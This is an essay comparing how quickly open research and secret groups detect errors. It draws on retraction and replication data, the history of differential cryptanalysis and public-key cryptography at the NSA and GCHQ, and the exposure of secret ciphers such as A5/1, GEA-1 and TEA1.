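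Publishers have reasons to be slow. They must investigate, which costs money, and they may fear for their reputation or expect the authors to sue. They also differ enormously, as Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found by comparing 46,087 retractions:

| Publisher | Median delay (days) | Retractions per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 | 18 |
| ACM | 189 | 6 |
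| Hindawi | 480 | 320 |
| Elsevier | 558 | 4 |
| Springer Nature | 643 | 9 |
| IOS Press | 651 | 284 |
| Taylor & Francis | 758 | 7 |
| SAGE | 818 | 5 |
| Wiley | 940 | 6 |
| PLoS | 1,568 | 27 |

PLoS, the slowest of the publishers compared, lets anyone read its papers for free, so free access evidently doesn't guarantee quick correction. But a long median delay can also be a sign of diligence, because a publisher that re-examines old papers will record longer delays than one that leaves them alone. PLoS retracts almost seven times as large a share of its papers as Elsevier does.

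A short median time to retraction can also mislead. Almost all of the IEEE's retractions are conference papers, and more than 9,000 of its notices give little or no information about the reason. Hindawi, another open-access publisher, owes its high rate to mass retractions, which Oppenlaender links to Wiley's takeover and the investigations that followed. Anyone could have read those papers earlier, but Wiley had the motive and the authority to retract them.

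Joëts and Mignon report that subscription journals retract papers faster than open-access ones, but this is weak evidence against openness. They classed only 841 articles, about 3 percent of their sample, as coming from subscription journals, which is implausibly few for a sample that includes the big commercial publishers.

Even a retraction does not fully correct an error, because people go on using the paper. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a study of suspect clinical trials that other articles had cited more than 10,000 times. Retractions and editorial warnings had no meaningful effect on how often researchers cited the trials. Wikipedia has the same problem, even though anyone may edit it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked how long citations of retracted papers stayed on its pages without a warning,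 and many were still uncorrected when data collection ended.

### Errors that nobody retracts

Retraction data leave out every error that nobody found. Suppose a field publishes 100 seriously flawed papers, retracts ten of them after an average of two years and never notices the flaws in the other 90. Its retraction data will show an average delay of two years, even though most of the flawed papers are never corrected.

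Venturini and colleagues found that journals had retracted only 0.12 percent of the papers published in 2021. Steen and colleagues counted one retraction for fraud per 24,000 articles published between 1973 and 2011, and they cite a review of surveys that found 2 percent of scientists had committed fraud at least once. The retraction rate is per article and the survey rate is per scientist, so they can't be compared directly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many fraudulent papers remain in the literature.

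The share of papers that journals retract has doubled about every five and a half years. This could mean that research is getting worse or that more people are catching bad work. In The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates a symptom of a strained system* (2026), Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, calls the increase a sign "that the record is being cleaned up".

Replication gives a less selective picture, because researchers can choose papers without waiting for a complaint. The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) used new data to test 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most of the tests were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time.

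The replications produced a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original for 49 percent of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The New York Times (2026) reports that earlier projects replicated only 39 percent of 100 psychology papers and fewer than half of 50 results in cancer biology.

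A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was wrong. The second study may have differed in a way that mattered, or it may have missed a real effect. SCORE's success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent, depending on which of thirteen criteria defined success. The team chose only positive findings, and chance will have exaggerated some of them, so some effects were bound to be smaller in the replications.

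Still, if even a fraction of the failures reflect real mistakes, there are many more wrong findings than retractions. Wrong findings also stand for longer than retracted ones. SCORE published these results in 2026, between eight and seventeen years after the original papers. Colleagues may have doubted some of the findings much earlier, but nobody had published such a thorough test of many of them.

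### Faults in public code

Computer code is a second measure, because a reader can run it and see exactly what the author did. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), Abel Brodeur and colleagues rechecked 110 articles from twelve leading journals that require authors to publish their data and code. Teams of researchers reran the original analysis and then tried reasonable alternatives.

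The teams reproduced the published results 85 percent of the time, and 72 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant when the teams varied the analysis. But they found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Many were harmless, but some authors had duplicated large numbers of observations or mislabelled the main variable for many of their subjects. Brodeur and colleagues think a quarter is probably an underestimate, since many authors did not share their raw data and the teams may have missed some mistakes. Teams with more coding experience found more results that did not hold up.

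These articles had already passed peer review at leading journals, but reviewers rarely see the data or code, so they had little chance of catching such errors. After publication anyone could look, but finding the errors took a team that had agreed to spend time on the work, which took an average of 13 working days.

Serious faults can go unnoticed the same way in widely used software. OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. From March 2012 until April 2014, its published code contained a flaw, later named Heartbleed, that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Any programmer could have inspected the faulty lines during those two years, and many companies that depended on them had good reason to. Anderson's doubt that volunteers would examine dull but important code was justified here.

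### Why some claims collapse within weeks

Open science can also find errors within weeks. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop cell. By early May several leading laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists had stopped believing the claim. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. Other laboratories made their own samples, and by mid-August they had traced the apparent signs of superconductivity to impurities and ordinary magnetism.

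Both claims would have been very valuable if true, so physicists dropped other work to test them. The ingredients were cheap enough for many laboratories to try. A laboratory that disproved either claim could expect its result to make the news, whereas failed replications in ordinary fields rarely do.

Fraud in medical research can be much harder to expose. The anaesthetist Joachim Boldt has 129 retractions, the most of anyone in Oppenlaender's data. Journals retracted 69 of his papers for fraud in 2011, after an average of almost seven years, according to Steen and colleagues. Fraud takes almost twice as long to retract as plagiarism, possibly because a reader can detect plagiarism by comparing two texts, but nobody can tell from a printed table whether the doctors really measured the patients.

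Medical fraud is sometimes caught quickly. Joëts and Mignon mention a COVID-19 paper by Mehra and colleagues that was published in May 2020 and retracted by June. Doctors were making urgent decisions about the disease, so they had an immediate reason to question the data.

Papers are easier to check when their data is available. Another part of SCORE looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24 percent, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Researchers could at least approximately reproduce 91 percent of the papers they tested when the original data and code were both available, but only 38 percent when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. Some of those failures may reflect mistakes in the rebuilding, so a critic who gets a different answer can't be sure who made the error.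 Anyone could read most of these papers, but without the data even a competent outsider could not fully check them.

The evidence on whether a larger readership speeds up correction is more mixed. Steen and colleagues tested this using the impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. High-impact journals retracted fraudulent papers sooner, but the impact factor explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the delay. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which covers 225 papers on ear, nose and throat medicine, found that high-impact journals took longer.

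Most readers want to use a paper rather than test it. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, blogging as deevybee (2026), examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals had withdrawn or retracted between 2021 and 2025. Critics had commented on 58 percent of them on PubPeer beforehand, and ten prolific commenters were the first to raise a problem in 27 percent of the cases. Their comments did not necessarily cause the retractions, but a few volunteers were evidently doing much of the checking in science.

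Few scientists have a career reason to check published work for errors. Tyner and colleagues describe a research culture that rewards novel findings and discourages correcting errors, so critics rarely earn the recognition that Merton's argument relied on. Exceptions occur when finding faults is deliberately rewarded, as in public cipher competitions, or when a sponsor pays for the work, as DARPA did for SCORE.

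None of these studies randomly assigned papers to be open or closed, so they can't isolate the effect of access. They suggest that access matters less than whether somebody has the motive, time and data to check. To be faster than open science, a secret laboratory would have to find the kinds of flaws that journals retract in less than about two years. Open science takes far longer to find many other flaws.

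## How far ahead of open cryptography were the NSA and GCHQ?

Secret laboratories don't publish retractions, so nobody can calculate how long their mistakes usually last. In cryptography, however, insiders have revealed when closed groups made several discoveries that open researchers later repeated independently. The longest documented lead is about sixteen years, for differential cryptanalysis, and the shortest is about three months.

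### How differential cryptanalysis works

DES encrypts messages in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit secret key. It splits each block in half and puts the halves through sixteen rounds of mixing. In each round, it combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to change the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four.

The unknown key bits stop an attacker from tracing a message through these rounds. DES adds them to the message with an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. As Coppersmith explains, differential cryptanalysis gets around the key by comparing two messages:

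1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and gets the target machine to encrypt both.
2. The key cancels out of the comparison. If a and b are the message bits on their way into an S-box and c is the key bits, the two inputs are a ⊕ c and b ⊕ c. The difference between them is (a ⊕ c) ⊕ (b ⊕ c) = a ⊕ b. The attacker knows neither input but does know how they differ.
3. The attacker predicts how the outputs will differ. For any given difference, an S-box has 32 possible pairs of inputs. In Coppersmith's example, the input difference is 110100, and eight of the 32 pairs give the output difference 0010. If all sixteen output differences were equally common, only two pairs would.
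4. The attacker follows the likeliest differences from round to round. If the two encrypted messages differ in the predicted way, they probably took the predicted path, and the attacker can use them to work out the key.

Long paths are unlikely because the probabilities for each round multiply. The best path for an attacker sends differences into three neighbouring S-boxes in one round and into none in the next. Coppersmith calculates that this path holds over two such rounds with probability 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

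In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (1993), the Israeli cryptographers Biham and Shamir used a path that has to beat odds of 1 in 234 six times, so it works for about one pair of messages in 234⁶, or 2⁴⁷. Covering the one remaining round in the obvious way would have multiplied the work by 234 and made the attack slower than trying every key. They found a way through that round, the cipher's first, that did not lower the odds, and their attack needs about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages.

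DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 500 times the number of chosen messages the attack needs, although a symmetry in the cipher halves the number of keys an attacker must try. Coppersmith thought this comparison made the attack look more practical than it was. An attacker can try keys on their own computers, but must get the target machine to encrypt all the chosen messages, which he considered infeasible.

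### Who knew about the attack, and when?

IBM's 1974 design team called the technique the "T attack", according to Coppersmith. One of the team's rules for resisting it allowed no more than eight of the 32 pairs to share an output difference, so his example is at the limit. Another rule made the three-box path less likely to succeed.

He is describing his own team's work, but anyone can check the published S-boxes for these safeguards. In 1976 a group that included Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford worked out several of the rules by reverse engineering, without knowing about the attack those rules defended against.

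Open researchers reached the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* showed how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. According to Coppersmith, Biham and Shamir had been working on the technique only since 1988, so the sixteen-year lead doesn't mean that outsiders needed sixteen years of work. Few outsiders were studying ciphers seriously when the lead began.

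It is less clear what the NSA knew. Coppersmith writes that after IBM's talks with the agency, the design rules were kept secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened the American advantage over other countries. The NSA must therefore have known about the technique by the time of those talks, but this does not show that it knew first.

The NSA has since credited one of its own mathematicians with creating the technique, in the Hall of Honor biography *Richard “Dickie” George*. A tribute from George's employer is weak evidence that he created it before IBM did.

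George spent a year reconstructing the story from old documents and gave his account at a conference in 2011. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes him as saying the NSA "had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough. Coppersmith describes the S-boxes as IBM's design and says only that the NSA gave technical advice. George admitted that the notes of the agency's teams did not all agree, so the documents may not be enough to establish who did what.

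If George is right, closed reviewers found and corrected a weakness in a submitted design, but if Coppersmith is right, the designers avoided it themselves. Either way, closed researchers dealt with the problem before the government adopted DES in 1977. Open researchers would probably not have recognised it until about 1990, when banks would already have relied on the cipher for more than a decade.

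However, the same secrecy left other people's ciphers vulnerable. FEAL's designers could not guard against a technique that IBM and the NSA were hiding, and Biham and Shamir used it against many similar ciphers. As with the American wartime measurements of carbon, the closed group avoided a mistake but let outsiders keep making it.

### How GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography

The British case concerns a new kind of cipher. With an ordinary cipher, the sender and recipient must share a secret key, and delivering keys safely to thousands of soldiers is expensive. In 1969 the British military asked James Ellis for help. He worked at the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, in the section that protected British communications.

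Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalled that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required some secret knowledge, so nobody had any incentive to look for an alternative. He changed his mind when he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient, who had made it, could subtract it.

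In January 1970 Ellis circulated a proof that a written cipher could work on the same principle. GCHQ's experts agreed with the proof but spent three years looking for a practical method without finding one, according to Simon Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*. In September 1973 GCHQ hired Clifford Cocks, a young Cambridge mathematician who knew very little about encryption. When his mentor mentioned the problem, Cocks solved it in about half an hour. He did not know that his colleagues had been stuck on it, and Singh suggests that this may have helped him.

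The method in Cocks (1973), *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number. In a small example, the recipient picks the prime numbers 5 and 7 and announces only their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the power of 35, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the two primes to calculate two decoding powers, 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18³ by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both results is 2, the original message. An interceptor who knew 35 and 18 would first have to find the two primes. That is easy for 35, but nobody has published a practical way to do it for very large numbers on an ordinary computer.

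Cocks explained his idea to Malcolm Williamson, a school friend who had also joined GCHQ. Williamson thought it too good to be true. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake. He found none, but came up with a method of his own, which he described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974).

He later devised a simpler one. Both sides know a number x, and each picks a secret number, a or b. One sends xᵃ and the other sends xᵇ. They do all the arithmetic in a finite number system where it is hard to work out a from xᵃ or b from xᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both get xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key.

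American academics discovered all this independently. The dates of the documents give these leads, with differential cryptanalysis for comparison:

| Discovery | Closed group | Open publication | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
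| Encryption based on factoring, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange using xᵃᵇ | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure may be too low. Ellis says Williamson thought of the method long before he wrote it down, although Singh dates Williamson's discovery to about the same time as Hellman's.

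GCHQ revealed the work only in December 1997, and outsiders had to take much of the story on trust. In *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999), the historian Judith Field complained that the agency had released electronic versions but would not provide the originals. Diffie nevertheless accepted the British claim. GCHQ has since published two of Ellis's 1970 papers, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*. Former NSA director Bobby Inman also claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell reports that nobody has substantiated this.

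### Why did GCHQ make so little use of it?

Singh's explanation is that the discovery came too early. Public-key encryption needs far more computing power than a cipher like DES, and the computers of the early 1970s were too slow for it.

GCHQ documents suggest that speed was only part of the problem. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, estimated that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, and that special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph. He concluded that GCHQ could build such a system with existing technology, but the theory still needed work.

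He had also come to doubt "the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he could not prove that his method was secure. He acknowledged that nobody had proved ordinary ciphers secure either, but the lack of proof still worried him. He hoped that someone who knew more number theory could choose suitable values for his method, and regretted that he lacked the background to follow the relevant open research on the complexity of calculations. He asked his readers to look for a flaw.

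Campbell blames this on secrecy. An academic with the same doubts could have asked the best mathematicians in the world, but Williamson could ask only his cleared colleagues. He did get some help, and thanks two people for pointing out that the method would work with a wider choice of number systems, but outsiders had the expertise he was asking for.

The method was sound enough for Diffie and Hellman's version to become widely used, so outside scrutiny would probably not have exposed an error, but it might have given GCHQ more confidence in the result. When many capable strangers attack a published cipher and fail, its users have some reason to trust it. Five hours of work by one sceptical friend is much weaker evidence, even if he reaches the right answer.

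GCHQ's managers also missed the importance of its work. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to publish GCHQ's work to block the patent, but his superiors overruled him, according to Singh. GCHQ considered going public in 1984 but dropped the idea after a retired intelligence officer's memoirs embarrassed the government.

The discovery did not spread quickly through the rest of the secret world either. According to Schneier (1998) in *Crypto-Gram*, the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, dates from the mid-1980s. Campbell describes a leading American designer of arms-control verification systems who first learned from *Scientific American* about digital signatures, which use public-key methods to prove who sent a message. He started work at once, and by 1986 monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear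 test site was using RSA.

Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, after hearing rumours of the British work, and asked him how he had invented public-key cryptography. According to Singh, Ellis eventually replied, "You people did much more with it than we did."

### What the closed groups missed

The lead did not extend to every kind of attack. Shortly after Biham and Shamir's work, Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which looks for simple sums of input and output bits that match more or less often than they would by chance. Coppersmith reports that it needs about 10¹⁴ bytes of encrypted text, compared with 10¹⁵ for the differential attack. The attacker can also use any known messages instead of having to choose them.

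IBM had partly guarded against this. Its rules required that no single output bit of an S-box be too close to a simple sum of input bits. A stronger rule would have covered all fifteen combinations of an S-box's four output bits, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, the designers did not include it. He thought the stronger rule would have made DES more resistant, but that the attack was no practical threat even without it. Larger S-boxes would also have helped, but IBM could not have fitted them on a single chip in 1974.

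The design of DES doesn't show whether the NSA already knew about linear cryptanalysis. If it did, it either failed to pass the knowledge on or decided that the protection was good enough. If it didn't, an open researcher found a general method of attack before the best-staffed closed group in the world.

GCHQ also missed some public-key methods. Ellis admits that his colleagues did not anticipate the knapsack ciphers that Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented in 1977, though he adds that such ciphers are weak. Schneier says the British did not come up with the ElGamal algorithm, another public-key method, before academics published it.

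The agencies' forecasts could also be wrong. George said that none of the NSA teams evaluating DES expected it to stay in use as long as it did, so nobody planned for lengthening its relatively weak 56-bit key. Finding this weakness didn't require an agency's expertise, because anyone could read the key length in the published standard and work out how many keys an attacker would have to try.

In a later British project, a closed group found a serious fault in its own design. In 2007 researchers in GCHQ's security section proposed Soliloquy, a public-key method that they hoped would withstand quantum computers, which could break some existing ciphers. Between 2010 and 2013 they worked out a reasonably efficient quantum attack on it and cancelled the project. They disclosed this in October 2014, according to The Register's *GCHQ boffins quantum-busted its OWN crypto primitive* (2014).

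The fault therefore went undetected for between three and six years. That is longer than the median delay before a retraction, but the comparison is unfair to GCHQ, whose researchers had to invent a new attack to find the fault. They also stopped work on the design once they had found it, whereas journals often leave a paper unretracted for months after critics raise a problem. But other researchers working on related designs could not learn of the attack until GCHQ published it, and GCHQ could have chosen not to publish it.

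### What produced the leads?

Staff were probably the most important advantage. The NSA had many full-time cryptographers at a time when the open field barely existed. In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards asked the NSA to help with a public cipher because, George said, the agency basically had a monopoly on serious cryptographic expertise. The bureau's first call for proposals brought only a handful of requests for grants. A second brought three submissions, and only two were acceptable.

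Staff size can't explain everything, because Coppersmith names only ten developers of DES and mentions several consultants. They worked for IBM, which began the project when a bank asked it to protect the bank's cash machines. GCHQ's breakthrough also depended less on how many people it employed than on whom it hired. One new recruit with the right university training achieved more than its best experts had in several years. Ellis read unusually widely and collected obscure publications.

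The effect of money is harder to judge because none of these accounts gives a budget. They show the threat of a capable enemy more clearly. George explained that DES "had to be as good as advertised" because American banks and the government would use it. Anyone designing a cipher for such users has to assume that foreign agencies will attack it, so they have good reason to attack it first.

Cryptographers also have unusually decisive tests. If someone claims to have broken a cipher, others can give them an encrypted message and see whether they recover the key. If the full attack needs too much computation, they can try it on a weaker version of the cipher, as Biham and Shamir did with eight rounds of DES. A senior official cannot easily dismiss such a demonstration, so once someone has detected a fault, it should be easier to persuade others that it exists.

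An attack can prove that a cipher is weak but not that it is strong, which is why Williamson remained uneasy after finding no flaw. Confidence in a cipher therefore depends heavily on the number and variety of people who have tried to break it. The NSA lost its advantage in this respect when it helped to publish DES, which gave outsiders a serious problem to work on. An open community of cryptographers grew up around the cipher. George said that the agency had greatly underestimated this development and had "benefitted greatly" from watching outsiders evaluate DES and try to break it.

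## What happened when secret ciphers were disclosed?

Outsiders could study DES because the US government had published it. Mobile networks, card makers and police forces have relied on ciphers whose designs were secret, sometimes for decades. Outsiders obtained four of these designs and broke all four ciphers. But they have not broken Skipjack, which the NSA designed in secret and published in 1998.

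### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had a rule against depending on secret designs. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, code books or machines, which an army gives to so many people that it could lose some in any battle. The key, which the correspondents can change, must still be secret.

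In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and thought it realistic in the long run because designers must expect the enemy to find out eventually. Cryptographers call it Shannon's maxim (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023).

Both versions concern what designers should assume about the enemy, and a closed group can make the same assumption without publishing its cipher. Shannon's own paper began as a confidential report in 1946.

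Kerckhoffs went further than his principle and wanted the French army to replace secret methods with a cipher that military schools could teach openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it. One of his reasons was that ignorance led to mistakes. He was astonished that professors recommended wartime ciphers that a slightly experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He blamed this partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking, and thought officers would keep making blunders until they had studied it.

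A staff officer had already broken the War Ministry's cipher once. A coded dispatch arrived on a Sunday when the official responsible for such messages was away, so the minister asked the officer to try reading it without the key. He did so in a few hours. Kerckhoffs remarks that it was fortunate the officer was the minister's son.

### Four secret ciphers

A5/1 encrypts calls on GSM, the second-generation mobile phone network, and GEA-1 encrypted its mobile data. The MIFARE Classic chip card, used for public transport and to open doors, has its own cipher. TEA1 is one of several ciphers for TETRA, a radio system used by police and other emergency services.

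| Cipher | In use from | Design exposed | Break published | Time hidden | Exposure to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | 1991 | May 1999 | December 1999 | 8 years | 7 months |
| MIFARE Classic | 1994 | December 2007 | October 2008 | 13 years | 10 months |
| GEA-1 | about 2000 | June 2021 (outline in 2011) | June 2021 | about 21 years | none |
| TEA1 | late 1990s | August 2023 | August 2023 | about 25 years | none |

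The last column makes outsiders look faster than they were. For GEA-1 and TEA1, the same researchers published the design and the attack together, so the column leaves out the months they spent working in private. A list of broken ciphers also can't show how many secret ciphers were sound.

The weaknesses differed:

- A5/1 had subtle flaws in the way its internal registers moved and reset, according to Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, in *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC*.
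- MIFARE Classic had a short 48-bit key, poor random numbers and a cipher with a weak structure.
- GEA-1 had a 64-bit key but provided only about 40 bits of security.
- TEA1 reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

Each lost bit halves an attacker's work. GEA-1 was therefore about 17 million times easier to break than its key length suggested.

The exposure dates are also less clear than they look. Manufacturers could see A5/1 only under a non-disclosure agreement, but part of its design leaked in 1994. Anderson (1994) posted a reconstruction in *A5*, based on documents sent anonymously. He put the effective key length at 40 bits at most and pointed out a simple weakness. He also reported that GCHQ had stopped a Bradford University researcher from presenting a faster attack at a London meeting that month.

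If the 1994 leak counts as exposure, A5/1 was hidden for only three years, and the practical attack came five and a half years later. Outsiders moved much faster once they had the exact design, which Marc Briceno recovered from a phone in 1999 (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008, *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*). He also recovered A5/2, a weaker cipher for export markets, which other researchers broke immediately.

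A partial disclosure may achieve little, as happened with the cipher GEA-1. In 2011 Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette announced that they had reverse-engineered it, and they demonstrated on stage an attack that took less than 15 minutes. They had evidently found a serious weakness, but they didn't release the full design or the details of the attack, so other researchers couldn't check what was wrong. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) was the first public analysis. It came ten years later, after an anonymous source gave the researchers the design.

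Reverse engineering is a common way for secret ciphers to become public. Driessen (2013), in *Practical Cryptanalysis of Real-World Systems*, analysed secret designs that researchers had recovered this way from four systems used worldwide. Until a design is public, secrecy hampers attackers as well as honest testers, as in Anderson's later model of open and closed software. Once it is public, attackers benefit immediately, while the manufacturer may have millions of devices to replace.

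### Weaknesses that were probably deliberate

Some of these weaknesses were probably not errors at all, because the makers seem to have known about them.

The evidence is strongest for GEA-1. It fills three internal registers from the key, and two of them together should have almost 2⁶⁴ possible starting states. Beierle and colleagues found only 2⁴⁰. To test whether this could be bad luck, they replaced parts of the design with random alternatives of the same type. In a million tries, they never came close to so large a loss.

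Export rules also gave the designers a motive to weaken GEA-1. The European standards body ETSI, whose experts designed the cipher in 1998, required one that companies could generally export under the rules of the time. A French decree that year relaxed controls on ciphers that an attacker could break in at most 2⁴⁰ trials. Amzaleg and Dinur (2022), in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*, also describe the weakness as presumably intentional. ETSI has since told journalists that export rules limited the cipher's strength.

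GEA-1 had been through a closed review. Six organisations spent 429 working days on the project, about two years' work for one person. The evaluation team concluded that the cipher could be exported and that it gave "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping". It is unclear whether the reviewers missed the weakness or knew about it and considered 40 bits adequate. Either way, phone users could not have learned from the verdict that 24 bits of the key gave no protection.

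The weakness in its successor, GEA-2, looks more like an unintentional one. GEA-2 came about a year later, after governments had relaxed export controls, and Beierle and colleagues found no similar trick in it. They still broke it with about 2⁴⁵ units of work instead of 2⁶⁴, but their attack needs far more known data and is harder to use in practice.

TEA1 resembles GEA-1. Researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue, who exposed it in 2023, called its shortened key a backdoor. ETSI rejected that word and again pointed to export controls. Neither side suggested that the designers had shortened the key by accident.

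A5/1's weaknesses seem to come from both a political decision and technical mistakes. In 1994 Anderson passed on a rumour that NATO's signals agencies had quarrelled in the mid-1980s over how strong GSM encryption should be. Twenty years later, four engineers who had been involved gave a similar account to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. They said British negotiators had opposed the 128-bit key first proposed, according to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014). One of the engineers, Jan Arild Audestad, said the British wanted 48 bits.

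West Germany wanted strong encryption to keep East Germany from listening. In Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*, Audestad described the compromise as a 64-bit key with the last ten bits set to zero, which left 54 secret bits. Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot (2015) give 56 bits in *Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security*. These accounts are memories of talks held decades earlier, but Briceno and colleagues found ten zero bits in every version they checked.

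The attack announced in December 1999 did not use those ten bits, so it would also have worked on a full 64-bit key. The negotiators had chosen the short key, but nobody has shown that the flaws in the registers were deliberate. They may have been errors that stayed in service for eight years because few people could look for them.

The table therefore contains two kinds of evidence. MIFARE Classic and the structural flaws in A5/1 suggest that secrecy can delay the detection of mistakes. The designers of GEA-1 and TEA1 probably knew of the weaknesses from the start, but secrecy meant that operators, police forces and the public learned later of a decision that affected them.

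### Replacing broken ciphers

Disclosure did not lead to quick repairs. Researchers broke A5/2 in 1999, but the standards body for mobile networks did not bar it from new phones until 2007. ETSI banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013, yet some models released years later still supported it. Ruhr University Bochum (2021), where several of Beierle's colleagues work, reports that after the researchers contacted ETSI, it also agreed to drop GEA-2.

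The industry was slow even to accept that A5/1 had a problem. The GSMA, the network operators' association, responded to reports of new attacks by saying that none of the academic work had produced a practical attack on live networks. *Attacking phone privacy* (Nohl, 2010) reported that a computer with two graphics cards and two terabytes of fast storage could break A5/1 in seconds. Every GSM handset still had to support the cipher in 2015.

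Jøsang and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the A5 ciphers being built into the hardware of phones and base stations worldwide. A phone and a base station must also have an A5 cipher in common. By contrast, an operator can replace another secret GSM algorithm, which proves a subscriber's identity, by sending out new SIM cards.

Jøsang and colleagues contrast the slow change in mobile networks with what happened in Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi's first security system, WEP, appeared in 1999, and researchers soon found serious flaws. The IEEE, which is responsible for the standard, declared WEP obsolete in 2004. Jøsang and colleagues blame the slower change in mobile networks on political and then commercial interests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because a household can replace its own router, whereas a mobile operator has to keep serving old phones.

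GSM also had a flaw outside its ciphers. Barkan and colleagues showed that phones used the same key whichever cipher they were running. Anyone who could force a phone to use the weak A5/2 could therefore recover a key that also protected calls under stronger ciphers. These included A5/3, a newer cipher whose published design did not prevent the attack.

Police radio has had a similar problem. Midnight Blue told the Dutch authorities about a weakness in TEA1, one of the TETRA radio ciphers, in December 2021 and waited more than a year and a half before publishing so that users could protect themselves. ETSI advised worried users to add end-to-end encryption and later agreed to publish the TETRA ciphers.

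In August 2025 the same firm reported that it had extracted one such extra layer from a commercial radio. In at least one version, the 128-bit key had an effective strength of only 56 bits. Buyers could not easily have discovered this weakness, because the specification for the extra encryption was available only under a confidentiality agreement. The firm also found that the official fix for a separate fault from 2023 did not work.

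### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

The NSA's record with its Skipjack cipher is much better. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority listen in. Two government agencies would each hold part of each chip's key. The chip used Skipjack, whose design the NSA had classified, and critics asked why anyone should trust a cipher they could not examine.

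The government invited five outside experts to study the NSA's Skipjack cipher in secret. They were Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman. Tuchman had led the IBM team behind DES. The panel had only a few weeks, too little time to repeat the NSA's years of analysis, so it examined how the agency had designed and evaluated the cipher and ran some tests of its own.

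Their interim report of July 1993 found no significant risk that a shortcut attack would break Skipjack. They also considered an attacker who tried every key. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, 24 more than DES's. If the price of computing power halved every eighteen months, the cost of trying every Skipjack key would take 36 years to fall to what trying every DES key cost in 1993.

The reviewers also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on hiding its design, so it met Kerckhoffs's requirement even though it was classified. The government kept the design secret to prevent people from building compatible devices that did not give investigators access.

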